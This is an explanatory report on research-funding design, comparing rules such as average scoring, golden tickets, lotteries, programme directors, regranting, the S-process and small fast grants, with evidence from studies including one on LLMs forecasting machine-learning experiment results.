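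The newest models are better at predicting the results of AI experiments, though mostly on narrow problems. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Some of this caution is sensible, because a forecaster with limited information should make less extreme guesses. Still, a funder who relied on such forecasts would greatly underestimate how unusual a hit was.

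*TasteVal* (2026) gave 20 models and 24 researchers the same budgets for experiments on eight AI research tasks, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts' baseline. The models made progress by improving known methods, not through novel ideas. The tasks also came with the problem already chosen, whereas choosing the problem is much of a funder's job.

Kanke's study comes closer to that job, because the models chose what to investigate. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers, and they forecast the results better than the base rate alone would have. In biology, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found that models without special training could not beat the base rate. In Kanke's study, the model's top choice from each set of five was the one AI auditors valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a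 random pick, but taking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. When models ranked experiments from the proposals alone, they put non-obvious ideas first less often than chance. This is a poor sign for anyone hoping to use such models to find contrarian bets, although the study had no human comparison.

Some tests of research judgement reward agreement with other researchers, so a model would lose marks for recognising a good idea that everyone else had overlooked. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE* from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences after discussion. They estimate that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time, while the best model agreed 60% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that research communities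 went on to do, and found that the models fell well short of the communities' taste.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) comes closest to testing whether hits can be predicted. It used citations to train a model to judge the potential impact of research. The model's judgements held up on papers from later years and in unfamiliar fields. But a neglected programme may attract few citations for decades, and even a highly cited paper is usually not a breakthrough.

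None of these studies shows that anyone can pick rare breakthroughs from a list of neglected programmes, and successes are so rare that even a good forecaster would pick mostly failures. If a model matched the best accuracy on ordinary AI ideas and correctly classified 77% of both the successes and the failures among the 200 programmes above, it would select about three of the four successes and 45 failures. Each programme it selected would therefore have about a 6% chance of success.

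## Choosing a rule for selecting proposals

A funder who can't identify breakthroughs in advance still has to choose among proposals, and the funder's advisers usually disagree. The same advice can lead to very different grants, depending on how the funder combines it.

### Five proposals and seven rules

Suppose a funder has $200,000, enough to pay for one project in full. Four reviewers score five proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is the best.

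| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.25 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.25 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5.75 |

| Rule | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Fund the proposal with the highest average | A |
| Golden ticket | Let one reviewer overrule the rest of the panel | C, if reviewer 3 uses the ticket |
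| Preference for disagreement | Add a bonus to the average when scores are spread out | B |
| Lottery | Draw at random from proposals that average at least 6 | A, B or D, with equal chances |
| Programme director | Let one expert read the reviews and decide | Any of the five, perhaps E if it fills a gap in the programme |
| Regranting | Give each reviewer $50,000 to grant alone | $100,000 to B, $50,000 each to C and E |
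| S-process | Give each reviewer $50,000, which an algorithm spends in small steps on whatever that reviewer values most at the time | About $69,000 to B, $50,000 to C, $37,000 to E, $31,000 to A and $13,000 to D |

The bonus for disagreement in this example is 0.1 points per unit of variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean). Each of B's scores is 2.5 points from their mean, so the variance is 6.25. The bonus raises B from 6.5 to about 7.1, just above A.

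### A test of the golden ticket

Supporters of golden tickets argue that a lone enthusiastic reviewer may see merit that the average score hides. Wang tested this idea on 10,625 submissions from 2017 to 2024 that were rejected by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. The conference publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. Wang gave each paper a percentile rank for its citations over two years, compared with other submissions from the same year.

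Wang then asked which rejected papers each rule would have selected if the conference could have accepted 10% more papers. To simulate a golden ticket, Wang chose the papers with the largest gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Average citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
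|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.6 points higher | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 points higher | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone enthusiast (golden-ticket signal) | 1.1 points lower | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Continuing down the average-score ranking beat using the golden-ticket signal by 7.75 percentile points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The golden-ticket signal did about as well as a lottery, with a difference inside the five-point margin that Wang treated as negligible. Wang set this margin after seeing preliminary results, and the data could not rule out a larger difference when there was room for only 5% more papers. Choosing by the highest single score worked well only because papers with one very high score tend to have high averages too, and it had no clear advantage once Wang adjusted for the average.

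The gap between the top two scores is an imperfect stand-in for a ticket. Proposal B in the example has no such gap because two reviewers love it, yet either of them might have used a ticket on it. Another of Wang's tests covers such cases by comparing pairs of rejected papers with the same average score, year and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance threshold. Across 698 pairs, the papers with such a supporter ranked 0.17 points higher, well within the margin of error.

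Wang is cautious about applying this result to funding. The data come from conference papers, which report finished research, and no reviewer used a real ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket might save it for an exceptional proposal, or might know something that is not reflected in the score. Wang also could not find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers.

The study's most important limit for a hits-based funder is that Wang measured the average citation percentile, which rare breakthroughs barely affect. Each rule selected 686 papers, so replacing a middling paper with the most cited one of its year would raise the average by only about 0.1 points. The study is good evidence against using golden tickets to improve the typical grant, but it provides little evidence about whether they find more hits.

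### Golden tickets in practice

Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, has used a form of golden ticket since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, a programme for unorthodox research. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are. Wang describes the ticket as a guarantee of funding, but according to the foundation, a reviewer can flag one idea, and the board then needs strong arguments to reject it. Villum Fonden's *The VILLUM Experiment* reports that an early round gave 71 million Danish kroner to 39 ideas, an average of about 1.8 million each.

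Studies of the programme have focused on how grantees experience it. Aarhus University's *Fun and less fun funding* describes interviews with 24 recipients, and a study that Wang cites used interviews and surveys about risk. Interviews and surveys can't show whether the ticket led to better research. Even excellent results would be hard to credit to the ticket, because the programme also hides applicants' names and asks for risky ideas.

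The NSF has proposed golden-ticket trials in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, though Wang notes that the proposal doesn't include an evaluation of outcomes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests a trial design for the NIH that would include one. The agency would randomly choose which review panels could use tickets, then compare the novelty and impact of the projects that the two groups of panels funded.

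Such a trial could measure average results fairly quickly, but measuring hits would take far more projects. If tickets raised the share of hits from 0.5% to 1%, a trial would need roughly 4,700 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could still show whether tickets lower average quality and whether reviewers use them on unusual work. Reviewers would have plenty of proposals to choose from. In one set of Swiss applications that Wang examined, 22% of the unfunded proposals had a score above the funding line from at least one reviewer.

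### Whether disagreement is a good sign

Many scientists like some disagreement among reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to act as funders. The researchers ranked real projects, shown with invented scores from imaginary review panels. Raising a project's average score by one standard deviation made researchers 18 percentage points more likely to choose it. Raising the variance of its scores by one standard deviation added 1.8 percentage points. On average, researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance, the same rate as in the example above.

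Researchers valued disagreement more when a project was close to their own work, even though specialists in the medical school experiment gave lower scores to proposals in their own area. A specialist may score harshly and still recognise that a divided panel can mean an interesting idea. Carson and colleagues also found that scientists gave about equal weight to very good and very bad scores, so the results don't support using golden tickets to correct for an excessive fear of criticism.

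In a second study, this preference changed with the budget. 250 researchers chose four projects out of ten. When they then had to drop one, they tended to drop projects with more disputed scores, but when they could add a fifth, they did not especially favour disputed ones. A funder with a shrinking budget should therefore expect its advisers to become more cautious.

Carson and colleagues estimated that a funder would change about 5% of its decisions by following the scientists' preferences, or 10% by following the specialists'. But the experiment measured what scientists prefer, not which projects succeed, and only about 9% of the researchers contacted completed either study. In Wang's data, choosing the most disputed papers did worse than choosing by average score and showed no clear advantage over a lottery. Disagreement therefore seems more useful for deciding between proposals with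 similar average scores than as the main reason to fund one.

### Leaving the choice to a programme director

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, gives much more power to individuals. It hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. A director designs a programme around a technical problem, collects outside reviews of the proposals, and lets applicants reply to them. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

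*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. Among 165 completed projects, 55% would have been rejected if directors had funded the proposals with the highest average scores. That share would have been about 69% if directors had ignored the scores, so they considered the scores but often overruled them.

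Directors were more likely to choose a proposal that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if other reviewers gave it low scores. This preference held after Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the median score. In interviews, some directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. They could also discount a reviewer who was always harsh or was commenting outside their field. This information was not available in Wang's simulation of tickets.

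The projects that directors funded despite low scores did as well on average as the other funded projects in producing publications, patents and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment. That is encouraging, but the follow-up lasted only a few years, and a project can produce patents or attract investment without transforming the energy system. There were also no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, so the study cannot show what the agency gave up by rejecting them. Directors also managed the projects they chose, which may have improved the weaker ones.

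ARPA-E's directors had little to gain from caution because they could not build long careers at the agency. The NSF staff who spent little of their budget for high-risk research show that discretion alone doesn't produce bold grants. Giving one person the decision also makes the programme depend heavily on that person's judgement.

### Lotteries among good proposals

The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery for one of its grant schemes. Reviewers screen the proposals, and the acceptable ones enter a random draw for funding. Wang cites a survey in which the scheme's applicants favoured random selection by about two to one. In another survey, scientists rejected a purely random system but accepted a draw after peer review.

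Heyard and colleagues (2022) proposed a more limited lottery after analysing scores from the Swiss National Science Foundation. The funder would support the clear winners, reject the clear losers and draw lots only among proposals close to the funding line, where a small difference in score is weak evidence that one proposal is better than another. This keeps the useful information in the ranking.

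Wang's results don't count against this kind of lottery, because the lottery in that study drew from all the rejected papers, including the weakest, while real funders usually remove poor proposals before the draw. But this screening limits how much a lottery can help contrarian research. In the example, proposal C never enters the draw because three of its four reviewers dislike it.

A lottery also lets a funder measure what its money changed. Chance alone decides which proposals in the draw win, so the funder can compare what later happens to the winners and the losers. Under any other rule, the winners might have done better even without the money.

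### Regranting

Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget to grant on their own judgement. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. For 2026 it proposed starting budgets of about $100,000 each, with more for people who make promising grants.

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. The professional has already funded the best projects they know of, while a new regrantor can start with opportunities the professional has never seen. Adding regrantors is also easier than hiring and managing more foundation staff. In 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker spent $7,200 on five weeks of research by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Long later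 founded Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems. A review panel would probably never have seen this opportunity. Manifund also claims very high returns, but it picked the examples of success itself while raising money.

Personal contacts help regrantors find such projects but can exclude people outside their circle. Manifund acknowledges that any grantmaker's view is limited by networks, location and expertise, and sees this as a reason to have more grantmakers. But adding regrantors helps only if they know different people. Two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, were involved, alone or together, in four of the six successes that Manifund highlights. They may have excellent judgement, but a programme that relies on a few well-connected people is less diverse than one would expect from its number of regrantors.

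The other danger is favouritism, because a regrantor can support a friend, a colleague or a pet theory without persuading anyone else. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and they might hesitate to fund criticism of those companies. Publishing every grant, as Manifund does, makes favouritism easier to spot. A funder could also require regrantors to disclose personal ties and have a second person approve any grant that involves one. An open application form would let people apply without knowing a regrantor, although someone would still have to read the applications.

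### The S-process

The S-process, short for "simulation process", gives individuals control of money as regranting does, but also lets them respond to one another. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains, each adviser, or "recommender", estimates how much good each applicant would do with more money. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns allocating money, each time to the applicant they think would do the most good with more of it. Recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates until the last meeting. The funders make similar estimates to determine how much money to entrust to each recommender, and can adjust the final grants.

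In the example, suppose each reviewer's score is the value of the first dollar given to a proposal, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000. Reviewers 1 and 2 start with B. Once B has received about $44,000, another dollar for it is worth 9 × (1 − 44/200), or about 7, the same as the first dollar for A, so they divide the rest of their money between A and B. Reviewer 3 gives everything to C, while reviewer 4 starts with E and later adds D.

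Under simple regranting, B would have received $100,000, because neither of its supporters would have taken the other's grant into account. The S-process reduces this duplication while still letting reviewer 3 support C alone. Each reviewer controls a separate share of the money, so a reviewer who exaggerates their enthusiasm doesn't take money from anyone else's share. However, a grant of $13,000 may be useless to D if it needs $200,000. Applicants also gain by claiming they can use more money. If E persuaded reviewer 4 that it could use $400,000, the value of extra money would fall half as fast, and E would receive $50,000 instead of $37,000.

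The largest user of these recommendations is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with 12 recommenders and $34.3 million in recommended funding. The recommenders worked in three groups, and the algorithm added an artificial recommender that used the average of everyone's estimates. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, an AI safety research organisation, received a recommendation of $1,014,000. One group of three recommenders accounted for $1,002,000 of this, and the artificial recommender accounted for none. Most of the money was a pledge to match other donations.

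The average recommender may still have valued the organisation, because once enthusiasts have funded an applicant, others have less reason to add money. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, is a clearer sign that the system tolerates disagreement. It received a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly opposed it. The announcement doesn't report what the grants achieved, so readers can't tell from it whether the enthusiasts were right.

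Personal networks still matter. For its 2026 rounds, expected to total $20–40 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guaranteed consideration only to applicants who had first received a small grant from one of its "speculators", trusted people chosen by Tallinn or an adviser. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in earlier rounds had such a grant, but that figure doesn't measure how many applicants failed to get one.

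### Which rule suits which aim

For a funder who wants good results from a typical grant, ranking proposals by average score has the best evidence. Wang's results suggest that such a funder should spend extra money on the next proposals in the ranking. Where scores are too close to separate proposals reliably, a lottery is fairer and lets the funder measure what the grants achieve.

A funder looking for hits has more reason than other funders to let one person back a disputed proposal. A programme director is the better choice if the funder can find someone with deep knowledge of the field and protect them from blame for failures. The S-process suits a funder who trusts several people with different views and doesn't want any one of them to control everything. Regranting is most useful for finding small projects and people who would never apply. Golden tickets are easy to add to an existing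 panel, but a funder should test them on a small part of the budget first.

A funder can afford such a test even if most of the chosen projects disappoint. Suppose the funder makes 100 grants a year and lets reviewers use golden tickets for ten of them. If those ten are worth half as much as ordinary grants on average, leaving aside any hits, the funder loses the value of five ordinary grants each year. A hit that adds as much value as 20 ordinary grants would make up for four years of these losses, so the tickets would break even if one in 40 produced such a hit.

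## Giving small grants quickly

Besides choosing proposals, a funder must decide how much to give and how long to take. A funder who decides quickly knows less about each project, but small grants limit the loss from each mistake.

### Fast Grants

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, many virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on the new virus. *Quick grants from tech billionaires aim to speed up science research* (Stiffman, 2023) describes how Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought of Fast Grants during a five-minute call in March 2020. They raised more than $50 million, much of it from technology billionaires. By January 2022 they had given all of it to more than 260 projects, an average of about $190,000 each.

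Fast Grants gave grants of $10,000 to $500,000, according to its *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*. Applicants had to run an academic research group and already be working on something that could help within six months. Reviewers preferred cheap projects that would give quick results. Recipients could spend the money on any COVID-19 research, but had to send a short monthly update and post their papers online before peer review.

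Collison, Cowen and the scientist Patrick Hsu described the process in *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, a 2021 essay published by a16z. The application form took less than 30 minutes. The first winners heard within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks, compared with 200 to 600 days at NIH. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications. Every winning application had at least three reviews, but strong support from one or two reviewers could be enough, which made the process similar to a golden ticket.

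Each reviewer worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, which comes to four to eight minutes of reviewing per application. The founders doubt that more time would have changed many decisions, but they did not test this. The time saved is the most certain benefit of the scheme, because it doesn't depend on how good the research was. At half an hour each, 6,000 forms take 3,000 hours to fill in, or about 18 months of one person's full-time work.

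By the time of the essay, about 356 papers credited Fast Grants. One team at Yale showed that saliva tests for the virus could work as well as nasal swabs. Other grants helped increase genetic monitoring of new variants in the United States roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. The founders also paid for trials of existing drugs, but few took place, usually because university ethics boards were slow to approve them.

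Fast Grants took few contrarian bets. The founders write that they "picked the most obvious bets", and a large share of the money went to leading universities. The scheme is therefore better evidence that ordinary funders were slow than that they overlooked unusual ideas. Its public list of recipients includes Hsu, for work at Berkeley. A funder that decides within 48 hours has little time to sort out conflicts of interest, so it needs a rule for them before applications open.

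### What the winners said

The founders later surveyed their grantees. Of those who replied, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. With that freedom, 81% said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely. The 44% figure matters most to a contrarian funder, and it is the lowest of the four about unrestricted money. The founders did not say how many grantees replied, so the precision of these percentages is unknown.

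Fast Grants recipients may also spend more time raising money than most professors do, since most of them headed biomedical laboratories, which depend heavily on grants. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed 4,175 American professors in all major fields, who spent an average of 9% of their time raising money.

Of the grantees who responded, 64% said the work would not have happened without the money, and another 32% said it sped the work up by a few months. The founders are more cautious. They think most grantees would probably have found the money eventually, and estimate that some important work happened perhaps six months earlier than it otherwise would have. They also say that Fast Grants did not change when vaccines arrived.

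These answers cannot show that speed improved the science. The reviewers chose strong researchers who were already working on the problem and might have done well anyway. Winners may also have answered favorably because they were grateful or hoped for another grant. About 96% of applications were rejected, and the founders report no survey of those applicants, some of whom may have done the same work with other money. Comparing winners with rejected applicants would not isolate the effect of speed either, because winners also received money, freedom and a light reporting burden.

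In ordinary times, a funder could test the effect of speed by paying a randomly chosen half of its winners within two weeks and the rest after six months. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, which received money from Fast Grants, welcomed the new experiments in science funding. But he told Stiffman that people usually try to improve science "without good evidence" of whether their efforts have worked.

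Fast Grants has influenced other private funders, though they have not always copied its speed. The Arc Institute, a biomedical research centre that Collison helped to start in 2021, drew on lessons from Fast Grants but supports scientists for eight years at a time. The Experiment Foundation, a small nonprofit, is more like Fast Grants. It lets individual scientists, whom it calls "science angels", choose projects for grants that are mostly under $10,000. It made about 250 of these grants in three years with one half-time employee. However, its founders took the idea largely from a much older government programme.

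### NSF grants without outside review

The NSF introduced Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) in 1989 after complaints that reviewers were too conservative, as Seiken reports in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. At first the grants lasted one year and were worth up to $50,000. They might have helped Richard Condit, a forest biologist. The Scientist's *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research* reports that the NSF had told Condit he had a great idea for studying how tropical trees are related, but rejected it because he could not prove that his method would work.

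To apply for one of the NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER), a researcher usually discussed an idea with a programme officer, then wrote a proposal of a few pages, which the officer could approve without outside review. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, count 4,972 awards over 16 years, totalling $284 million, or under $60,000 each on average. In 2005 the NSF approved 76% of SGER proposals, more than three times its rate for externally reviewed ones. Officers had already discouraged weaker ideas in conversation, so the high rate doesn't mean they approved almost anything.

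Wagner and Alexander conclude that more than 10% of the projects had "transformative" results, a figure that advocates of small grants often repeat. The definition behind it was quite loose, though David Lang of the Experiment Foundation calls it rigorous in *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*. Wagner and Alexander describe transformative research in one place as work that goes beyond accepted theories, models and methods, but elsewhere they describe the successful 10% as creating whole new fields. Ten per cent of the 4,972 awards is about 500, and it is hard to believe that awards of this size created 500 new fields, or even one for every few awards.

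The method of choosing examples was also generous. The evaluators began with projects that grantees or programme officers had described as transformative, favoured those from before 2002 because their effects were easier to see, and then looked for support in citations and other documents. They describe five cases in detail but do not explain how they calculated the share for the whole programme. Before they started, they expected about 10% of projects to have significant results and 1% to have spectacular ones. The final figure is easier to believe as the share with significant results than as the share with spectacular ones.

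There was no comparison group either. An NSF plan for the survey, *Descriptive and Exploratory Study of the National Science Foundation's Small Grants*, included 580 people whose proposals the agency had declined between 2002 and 2007, but Wagner and Alexander report no separate results for them, so we can't tell whether 10% is better than ordinary NSF grants would have achieved by the same loose standard.

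The individual cases are still impressive. In the early 1990s, two researchers wanted to detect DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane. Nobody had yet proposed sequencing DNA this way in a refereed journal. An SGER grant helped them show that the method could detect DNA and measure its length, which laid the groundwork for a new way of sequencing it. Another grant let a biologist test whether a particular gene affected honeybee behaviour, when little theory or data supported the idea.

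The best evidence for SGER is its grantees' later success in winning ordinary funding. Two-thirds of those surveyed had based an ordinary proposal on their first results, or planned to. Among those known to have submitted one, 73% had won funding, 18% had been turned down and the rest were waiting. The usual success rate for reviewed proposals was about a quarter. This suggests that a small grant can turn an idea reviewers would doubt into one they will support, though the grantees may simply have been better than average.

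Even so, most SGER grants may not have gone to ideas that reviewers would have rejected. Only about a quarter of grantees said that an extremely important reason for applying was how a panel would likely react to a risky, new, controversial or unconventional idea. Others may simply have wanted a quick decision.

### Why officers used so little of the money

NSF officers could spend up to 5% of their funds on SGER, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suggest that the agency may not have rewarded officers for taking risks. They also argue that a success rate above 10% shows the officers were too cautious, since the National Academies had suggested in a 2007 report that about 3% of projects might be transformative. This argument is weak because a high success rate might equally reflect good judgement or a loose definition of success, and officers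 should not back worse projects just to lower that rate.

Workload probably mattered too. An officer had to arrange about 18 average-sized SGER grants to spend $1 million, and each required conversations that would have been less necessary with a review panel. The officer was also personally responsible for every failure, with no panel to share the blame.

The NSF later replaced SGER with two schemes, EAGER for exploratory research and RAPID for urgent work. Its director again urged officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them. Lang found that the two together never reached 3%, even in 2020, when the pandemic increased demand for RAPID grants. Lang proposes hiring managers whose only job is to make small, fast grants. This would deal with both the workload and the incentives, because such a manager could not make ordinary grants instead.

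In December 2025 the NSF raised the maximum EAGER grant from $300,000 to $400,000 and the maximum RAPID grant from $200,000 to $300,000 (*Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*, 2025). Higher limits may help with costly experiments, but they won't necessarily lead officers to make more of these grants. Most SGER grants were well below the limit, so the limit was not what held officers back. The NSF also has fewer people to make the grants, since by February 2026 it had only 65% of the staff it had employed a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*).

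### Whether the size of a grant changes the research

Supporters of small grants assume that such grants encourage different research, not just cheaper research. Myers and Tham tested this by asking each professor in their survey to imagine a grant that could pay for any project. They randomly set its value between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Each professor chose the two most important changes the grant would allow. The table shows the estimated differences in answers between the largest and smallest grants, and between the longest and shortest.

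| Change | Share choosing it | $100,000 instead of $2 million | 2 years instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge current projects | 61% | 8 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | 5 points lower | 2 points lower |
| Work faster | 36% | 7 points higher | 9 points higher |
| Move in new directions | 33% | 5 points higher | 1 point lower |
| Improve accuracy | 17% | 1 point higher | 3 points lower |

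Only three of these ten differences are statistically clear once Myers and Tham allow for testing so many at once. Smaller grants made professors less interested in enlarging current projects, and both smaller and shorter grants made them more interested in speed. The other results hint that smaller grants push professors towards new directions but away from risk, perhaps because a little money is enough to explore a subject but not to recover from a failure in it.

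The effects were small, considering that the largest grant was worth 20 times as much as the smallest. More realistic changes of 15–30% in size or length produced shifts of only one or two percentage points. But doubling a grant's length raised interest in risky projects by about seven percentage points more among professors with tenure than among those without it.

In a second experiment, professors compared a short grant with a longer one and named the amount that would make the two equally attractive. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Myers and Tham describe these preferences with the formula A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount, D is the duration and γ is the weight on money, which they estimate at about 0.77. Taken literally, this means that a professor given half the money would need about ten times as long to be equally satisfied. Myers and Tham conclude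 that a grant's terms matter more for who applies than for what the winners do.

This seems to conflict with the 78% of Fast Grants recipients who said they would change their research a lot. But the founders asked about removing the restrictions on all existing funding, while Myers and Tham changed the terms of one extra grant that was already unrestricted. Freedom from restrictions may matter more than a grant's size or length. Both surveys also asked about hypothetical funding, and only about 3% of the professors whom Myers and Tham contacted completed theirs, although those who did resembled the others in funding and publications. Myers and Tham tested no grant below $100,000 or shorter than two years, and did not vary how quickly the money arrived.

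### When a small, fast grant is enough

A small grant suits a contrarian idea best when a cheap experiment can show whether the idea deserves more money. Suppose a funder has 100 ideas, two of which would succeed, and a full trial of each costs $2 million. Funding all of them costs $200 million, or $100 million per success. Now suppose 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones would pass a $50,000 first test. The tests cost $5 million and leave about 21 ideas, which cost another $42 million to try in full. The funder can expect 1.6 successes, at just under $30 million each.

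The saving depends on how informative the test is. If it passed only 20% of the good ideas, the same share as the bad ones, each success would cost about $113 million, more than with no test. Marshall and Warren's theory about ulcers was a good candidate for a small grant. Neural networks in the 1980s were not, because a quick test on a hard problem would have failed on the slow computers of the time, even though the idea was sound.

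Small grants can also support researchers while they move between jobs or subjects. Manifund's grant to Rob Long did this, and several of SGER's best results came from established researchers who were changing direction. These grants need to arrive quickly, because someone whose salary ends next month can't wait 200 days for a decision.

Some ideas need far more money than a small grant provides before they can produce any evidence. No small grant could have tested whether LIGO would detect gravitational waves. Theoretical work needs little equipment but a lot of time. At the average salary in Myers and Tham's survey, a typical SGER grant would pay a theorist for about four months. SGER grants were also usually too short for training students. Asking for quick results from slow work like this would favour whatever part the researcher could finish soonest.

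Lang reports that an experienced funder found no correlation between a project's success and the size of its grant, and argues that funders should therefore prefer small grants. This is one funder's impression, and it may be misleading. If funders give larger sums to harder projects, large and small grants could succeed equally often even though the hard projects would have failed with less money.

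An idea that passes its first test also needs funding for the next stage. SGER grantees could apply to the NSF's ordinary programmes, but a contrarian researcher may face the same sceptical reviewers as before. In the example above, the tests account for about a tenth of the total cost. A philanthropist who expects no other funder to support the ideas that pass should keep most of the budget for them.

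## Funding people and programme directors for longer

Researchers who must show results within a few years tend to avoid projects that need longer. Some funders deal with this by giving a scientist a long award and the freedom to change direction. Others hire a technical expert for a few years to design a research programme, choose the teams and cancel projects that aren't working. Both rely more on one person's judgement than on a detailed plan approved by a panel, but they treat failure very differently.

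### Why a longer award could change the research

Suppose a familiar method gives a scientist a 50% chance of a success in each grant period. A new method either always works or never works, and there is a 28% chance that it works. A scientist guaranteed funding for two periods can expect 1 success from the familiar method. Trying the new method first, and going back to the familiar one if it fails, gives 0.28 × 2 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.92 expected successes. With three guaranteed periods, trying the new method first is better, because it gives 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 1 = 1.56 expected successes, compared with 1.5 from the familiar method.

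Suppose the funder offers up to three periods but renews the grant only after a success. The familiar method gives 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875 expected successes and the new one gives 0.84, so the scientist should again choose the familiar method. To encourage exploration, an award therefore has to be long and continue after an early failure. The economist Gustavo Manso developed a general theory in which the best incentives for exploration tolerate early failure and reward success later.

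### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American foundation, funds biomedical scientists' whole laboratories rather than particular projects. In the 1990s it appointed investigators for five years at a time (it now appoints them for seven), reviewed them leniently the first time, and gave temporary funding to those it dropped. Anderson (2013), in *Evaluation of the NIH Director’s Pioneer Award Program‐DP1*, puts the reappointment rate after five years at 80% and the average stay at 15 years. A standard NIH grant usually lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project.

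*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) used this contrast to test Manso's theory. It compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Choosing prizewinners made the groups broadly similar. To adjust for the remaining differences, the study estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier career and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled appointees. It also compared each group's output before and after the appointments, so that scientists who had always published more would not inflate the programme's estimated effect.

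By these estimates, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by about 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 96%. HHMI investigators also published about 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. After their appointments, they moved into new topics more than the prizewinners did.

The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers overall and 35% more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed (1.35/1.39 is about 0.97). Azoulay and colleagues saw the flops as a sign that HHMI had not simply picked rising stars, who ought to fail less often, but the nearly unchanged share makes this weaker evidence than it seems. The share of papers that reached the top 1% rose by about 41%, an excellent result that looks more like better research than a bigger gamble. The move into new topics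 is better evidence that the scientists were exploring.

HHMI's choice of scientists may still explain some of the improvement. The before-and-after comparison removes any constant difference in talent, but HHMI may be good at spotting scientists just before their best work. Its reviewers can consider unpublished results and a candidate's plans, neither of which appears in a publication record. HHMI also gives its investigators a lot of money, so even if the programme caused the whole improvement, the study couldn't separate the effect of freedom from that of a larger laboratory.

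### NIH's high-risk awards

NIH created the Pioneer Award in 2004 because of complaints that its ordinary grants were too conservative. Applicants wrote a five-page essay but needed no preliminary data and submitted no budget. A panel interviewed the finalists. Winners received $500,000 a year for five years and had to spend at least 51% of their research effort on the project. Unlike HHMI investigators, they also had to do something substantially different from their earlier work. NIH still runs the award and now offers $700,000 a year in direct costs.

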